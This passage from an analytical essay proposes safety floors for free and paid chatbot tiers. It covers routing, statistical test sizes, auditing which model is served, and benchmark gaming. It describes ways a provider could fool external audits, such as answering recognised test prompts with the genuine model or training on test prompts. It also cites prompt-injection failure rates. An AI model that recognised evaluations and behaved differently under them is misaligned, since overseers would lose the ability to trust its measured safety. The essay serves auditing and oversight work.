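The age predictor can miss teenagers and flag adults by mistake. Suppose 10 per cent of users are teenagers, and the predictor identifies 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of adults. Out of 1,000 users, 90 teenagers get the protected version, 10 don't, and 45 adults get it by mistake. OpenAI's guide gives no error rates, so the real rates could be much better or worse. The model also has to follow the teenage rules once they apply, and Luna did about as well as Sol when tested on this in August.

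### Routing sensitive conversations

A provider can also give everyone a model that needs little compute and send the riskiest messages to a better one. OpenAI began testing this in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT might switch for a single message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive topics, and then switch back.

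The Decoder pointed out two problems. OpenAI had first presented the router as a safeguard for "acute distress", but Turley's description covered emotional topics in general. Users also couldn't see that the model had changed unless they asked it.

Free users' access to the router has shrunk since then. By October 2025, OpenAI was sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant when a user had selected the automatic setting or a model without reasoning, so that help would arrive faster. It had just retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. The router then mattered much less for free users, because GPT-5 Instant already answered most of their questions. In December, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI stopped sending sensitive questions to a reasoning model, partly because it considered GPT-5.2 Instant better able to handle them.

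OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro users to reasoning automatically in September 2026, but kept an exception for safety. It seems to have made no equivalent statement about free users. Most likely, Luna now answers free users' sensitive messages itself, while a subscriber's message may still trigger extra reasoning.

It is unclear how much free users lose by this, because OpenAI has not published a measurement of the router's effect. It did report a large improvement from the October 2025 retraining. In the August tests, Luna gave slightly fewer unsafe replies than Sol in long conversations about self-harm, so sending those conversations to Sol at its quickest setting would probably not have made the replies safer. A router would be more useful for difficult medical questions, since Sol did clearly better on the questions from clinicians.

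For some requests, the weaker model is safer. When OpenAI's filters block a cybersecurity question to Sol, the user can retry it on a less capable model, which could do less damage if the request were malicious.

The cost depends on how many messages the router moves to the better model. If that model costs twenty times as much, moving 1 per cent of messages raises the average cost by 19 per cent, and moving 0.1 per cent raises it by about 2 per cent.

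ChatGPT's safety notes, which carry warnings from one conversation to another, are a cheaper way to help the small model. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the notes average scores of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some notes presumably contain mistakes. The notes currently cover only self-harm and harm to others.

Premise 3 is false for some risks, because free users get filters and notes that make up for part of what the model misses. But OpenAI's protections differ between models, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a model and its protections together are good enough. A provider would have to define "good enough" and test for it.

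### Defining the floor

A safety floor needs two limits for each category of harm:

- Ceiling: unsafe rate of the configuration ≤ *U*
- Gap: unsafe rate of the configuration ≤ unsafe rate of the reference + *δ*

A configuration is any combination of model, settings and safeguards that a user might be given. The reference is one configuration, such as the default for Plus subscribers. *U* is the highest acceptable rate of unsafe answers in that category, and *δ* is how much worse than the reference a configuration may be.

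The table applies these limits to OpenAI's August scores and to one injection test from the July card, and it shows why a floor needs both limits. It assumes a ceiling of 10 per cent and a *δ* of one percentage point. These values are illustrative, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty.

| Test | Sol, unsafe | Luna, unsafe | Does Luna meet the ceiling? | Is Luna within one point of Sol? |
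|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.8% | 3.5% | Yes | No |
| Extremism, with images | 5.0% | 7.0% | Yes | No |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 9.9% | 8.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Gore | 23.5% | 13.5% | No | Yes |
| Instructions planted in search results and function calls (July) | 9.0% | 10.3% | No | No |

If the rule limited only the gap between tiers, Luna would pass the gore category simply because Sol did worse. A provider could meet a ceiling on unsafe answers and still give free users twice as many hateful answers as subscribers, so the rule needs both limits.

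The gap limit gives the provider a reason to delay making the paid model safer, because the improvement could make the free model fail the limit without having changed. A sensible rule would keep the earlier paid model as the reference for a fixed period, perhaps three months, while the free model catches up. Paid models change often enough for this to matter, since GPT-6.2 began reaching subscribers less than seven weeks after GPT-6 Sol.

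The floor also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests, or a model that refused everything would pass. It needs a definition of unsafe behaviour too. OpenAI already writes detailed guides that describe ideal and undesired responses in sensitive conversations, and a provider could publish such guides along with the floor.

The hardest part is testing every configuration. Testing only the main model when demand is low provides little evidence about the others. A free user may get the main model or a fallback, use a voice mode that runs on a "mini" model, leave reasoning off, or continue a conversation after the software has dropped its beginning. If the provider switches to a more heavily compressed copy when its servers are busy, it has to test that copy separately, even if the copy runs for only an hour a day.

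### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a provider wants to show that unsafe answers in some category occur less than 0.1 per cent of the time. It tests *n* prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, the provider needs about 3,000 prompts with no failures. It can tolerate a few failures if it tests more prompts.

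| Failures found | Prompts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

A model can be safe enough and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05 per cent, half the ceiling, it has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without a failure. At 0.01 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. A provider that expects to be close to the ceiling should plan a much larger test from the start, because repeating a small test until the model passes would make the result meaningless.

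The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's newest filter. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.024 per thousand. That is higher than the 0.019 per thousand observed for the 2025 design, so the test doesn't firmly establish that the new filter is harder to break.

Grading mistakes also affect the bound. If an automatic grader misses a fifth of the unsafe answers, 3,000 prompts with no recorded failures show only that the rate is below 0.125 per cent. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 200, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail about 15 times, and people will have to check those answers.

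The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. To predict how a model will behave in everyday use, OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation. It takes past conversations from users who allow this, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. OpenAI used it to predict that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy. When the company checked the method on GPT-5.5, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI evaluated only Sol this way for that release, but a provider could also run the method on its free model.

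### Comparing two versions

Showing that a free model is at most *δ* worse than the reference takes more prompts. The usual formula for the number needed on each version is:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *δ*²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two unsafe rates. The 1.645 limits the chance of approving a model that is worse by *δ* to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives a model that is exactly as safe as the reference an 80 per cent chance of passing. If both rates are 5 per cent and *δ* is one percentage point, *n* is about 5,900 prompts per version. If the free model's true unsafe rate is half a point higher, which the floor allows, the same chance of passing requires about 24,600 prompts per version.

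Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce these numbers. As in McNemar's test, only the prompts on which exactly one version fails affect the comparison. If *d* is the share of such prompts and the two versions are equally safe, the formula becomes:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *δ*²

The table again assumes that each version fails on 5 per cent of prompts.

| Prompts on which both fail | Prompts on which exactly one fails | Prompts needed |
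|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (unrelated failures) | 9.5% | 5,900 |
| 2% | 6% | 3,700 |
| 3% | 4% | 2,500 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,200 |

Two models from the same family probably share many weak spots, so pairing should help, although randomness in each model's answers limits the benefit.

Published tests may be far smaller than this. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the August models and earlier ones on its tests for users under 18. But the score on eating disorders rose from 63.5 per cent in June to 80.8 per cent for Sol. If OpenAI's statement covers that result, and the company compared unpaired scores at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it can't have used many more than 50 prompts. A test that small couldn't detect a one-point gap between Luna and Sol.

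A safety floor that covers every configuration needs much more testing. Three models, two reasoning settings and two levels of server load make 12 configurations, and testing each on eight categories of harm takes 96 comparisons. If a service must pass all 96, one with a configuration that is too unsafe still has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, because that is the limit on the configuration's chance of passing its own test. But an acceptable service would almost certainly fail at least one comparison if it had only an 80 per cent chance of passing each. To give it an 80 per cent chance of passing all 96, each comparison would need about 19,000 prompts per version instead of 5,900, assuming the results are independent.

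Generating 1.8 million answers of 500 tokens, each to a 1,000-token prompt, would cost only about $1,500 at the September price of GPT-5.6 Luna. Writing realistic prompts and grading the answers would cost far more.

### Reasoning only when it is needed

If a configuration fails because it reasons too little, the provider can screen every message with a detector that uses little compute, and have the model reason at length only when the detector finds signs of risk. Anthropic's probe already works this way for filtering, selecting which exchanges get a check that uses more compute.

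Suppose an ordinary quick answer takes 300 tokens and the detector flags 5 per cent of messages.

| Tokens used on a flagged message | Average tokens per message | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 315 | 5% |
| 1,500 | 360 | 20% |
| 3,000 | 435 | 45% |

By comparison, using 3,000 tokens on every message would cost ten times as much as giving quick answers. The first row may be the most useful, because a few hundred tokens of reasoning gave much of the benefit in several of the experiments on factual errors.

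A false alarm matters less here than with a filter that blocks answers, because the user only has to wait a little longer. The provider can therefore make the detector quite sensitive, even though many of the messages it flags will be harmless. If 1 per cent of messages are risky and the detector catches nine tenths of them, about four in five flagged messages are harmless.

Missed messages limit the gain. If the detector catches a share *s* of risky messages, the unsafe rate on risky messages is:

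*s* × (rate with reasoning) + (1 − *s*) × (rate without reasoning)

Suppose quick answers to risky messages are unsafe 4 per cent of the time, and reasoning reduces this to 1 per cent. A detector that triggers reasoning for 90 per cent of risky messages lowers the overall rate to 1.3 per cent, while one that triggers it for half lowers the rate only to 2.5 per cent.

Even this is optimistic, because the risky messages that the detector misses are likely to be harder for the model to recognise too. If the detector misses a tenth of risky messages, and quick answers to those are unsafe 15 per cent of the time, they contribute 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate of unsafe answers. If reasoning still prevents three quarters of the failures on flagged messages, the rate falls from 4 to about 2.1 per cent, rather than to 1.3.

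For some risks, a provider could decide when to use reasoning without having to detect which messages are risky. Reasoning helps most consistently against instructions hidden in outside text, and the software can always identify when the model is about to read a web page or an email, so the provider could turn reasoning on every time. This would add to the provider's costs because free users often search the web, but an attacker couldn't avoid the reasoning step by writing a message that looked harmless.

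### Checking from outside

A provider could test one model and serve another. Researchers have mainly studied this problem in companies that sell access to open models, where an auditor can run a genuine copy for comparison.

Crude methods of checking which version of a model is running don't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the output of four open models from that of their 8-bit copies. The classifiers were right between 49 and 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach was about 98 per cent accurate at telling apart models from different families and 80 per cent accurate for larger and smaller models from one family. When asked about their own size or precision, models gave reliable answers less than 5 per cent of the time.

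Model Equality Testing, a method that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, compares whole sets of answers:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a genuine copy.
2. The auditor measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token.
3. The auditor shuffles the answers into two random groups, repeats the measurement, and does this perhaps a thousand times.
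4. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service is probably running something else.

The measure in step 2 is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. It is close to zero when both sets come from the same model.

Cai and colleagues found that this test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. It did better with larger models, but a provider could weaken it by sending only some requests to the 8-bit copy. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the genuine model. Checking the probabilities the model gives each token worked better, but not every provider reveals them.

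Later methods improve on this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the service among answers from the genuine copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The paper tests the method on compressed, retrained and completely replaced models. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the false alarms that honest companies could set off by running the same model in slightly different ways. It kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services tested and needed only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that swapped the model in 10 per cent of cases. An audit cost cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics chip.

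None of this can yet confirm which model a free ChatGPT user gets, because outsiders have no copy of Luna to compare with the model being served. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need a copy, because it compares a service with its own earlier behaviour. An auditor could use it to find out whether a model had changed since the provider's last safety test. A change might be an improvement, so it would be a reason to repeat the test rather than proof of a problem.

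Hardware could provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can certify which program it is running. If a provider agreed to install one, it could prove that the tested model is the one in use without revealing the model.

An auditor can also skip the question of identity and test safety directly, by sending the same prompts from ordinary free and paid accounts. This test would cover the filters and any routing, and it would work however the provider produced the answers.

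### Publishing results by plan

OpenAI's August card is the closest existing example of publishing results by plan, since it reports scores for Luna and Sol side by side at the settings most people use. Checking a safety floor would require more detail, starting with the number of prompts and failures behind each percentage.

Actual rates are also more useful than relative improvements. On financial, medical and legal prompts, OpenAI reported that answers containing an error were 62 per cent less common with Luna than with the old default, and 68 per cent less common with Sol. If the old model made errors in half its answers, Luna's rate would be 19 per cent and Sol's 16, a gap of three points. If the old rate was 5 per cent, the gap would be 0.3 points. Luna would therefore exceed a one-point limit on the gap in the first case but not in the second.

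Each result should come with the exact configuration, including the reasoning setting, the context window and which safeguards were on. Configuration mistakes are common enough to matter. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had set up the original test wrongly.

### Cost, refusals and tuning to the test

Some of the cost of a safety floor stays the same however many free users there are. For example, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time searching for jailbreaks that worked across many questions on GPT-5.6. The costs of filtering, routing and extra reasoning grow with the number of users, and in the examples above they range from about 1 to 45 per cent. The high end would be a serious burden for a free service that earns little, so a provider would have good reason to start with probes and short reasoning.

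Over-refusal is a stronger objection. If a service handles a billion messages a day, a filter that refuses 0.05 per cent of them refuses 500,000. Anthropic's filter covers only weapons of mass destruction. Eight filters for different harms, each with the same refusal rate, could together refuse up to 0.4 per cent of messages, about as much as the original version of Anthropic's filter. Most of the people refused would have asked something harmless. Sending doubtful messages to a better check, as the newer version does, reduces over-refusal, and testing against the floor's limit on refusals of harmless messages would show how much remains.

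The provider could also train its models on the test prompts, or on close copies, which can lower the measured failure rate without making other answers safer. The best defence is to have an outside body write new prompts for each round, keep them secret until the test is over, and send them from ordinary-looking accounts. Some of the prompts can come from recent conversations, as in OpenAI's deployment simulations. A provider that did well on old prompts but badly on new ones would have shown that its floor didn't hold.
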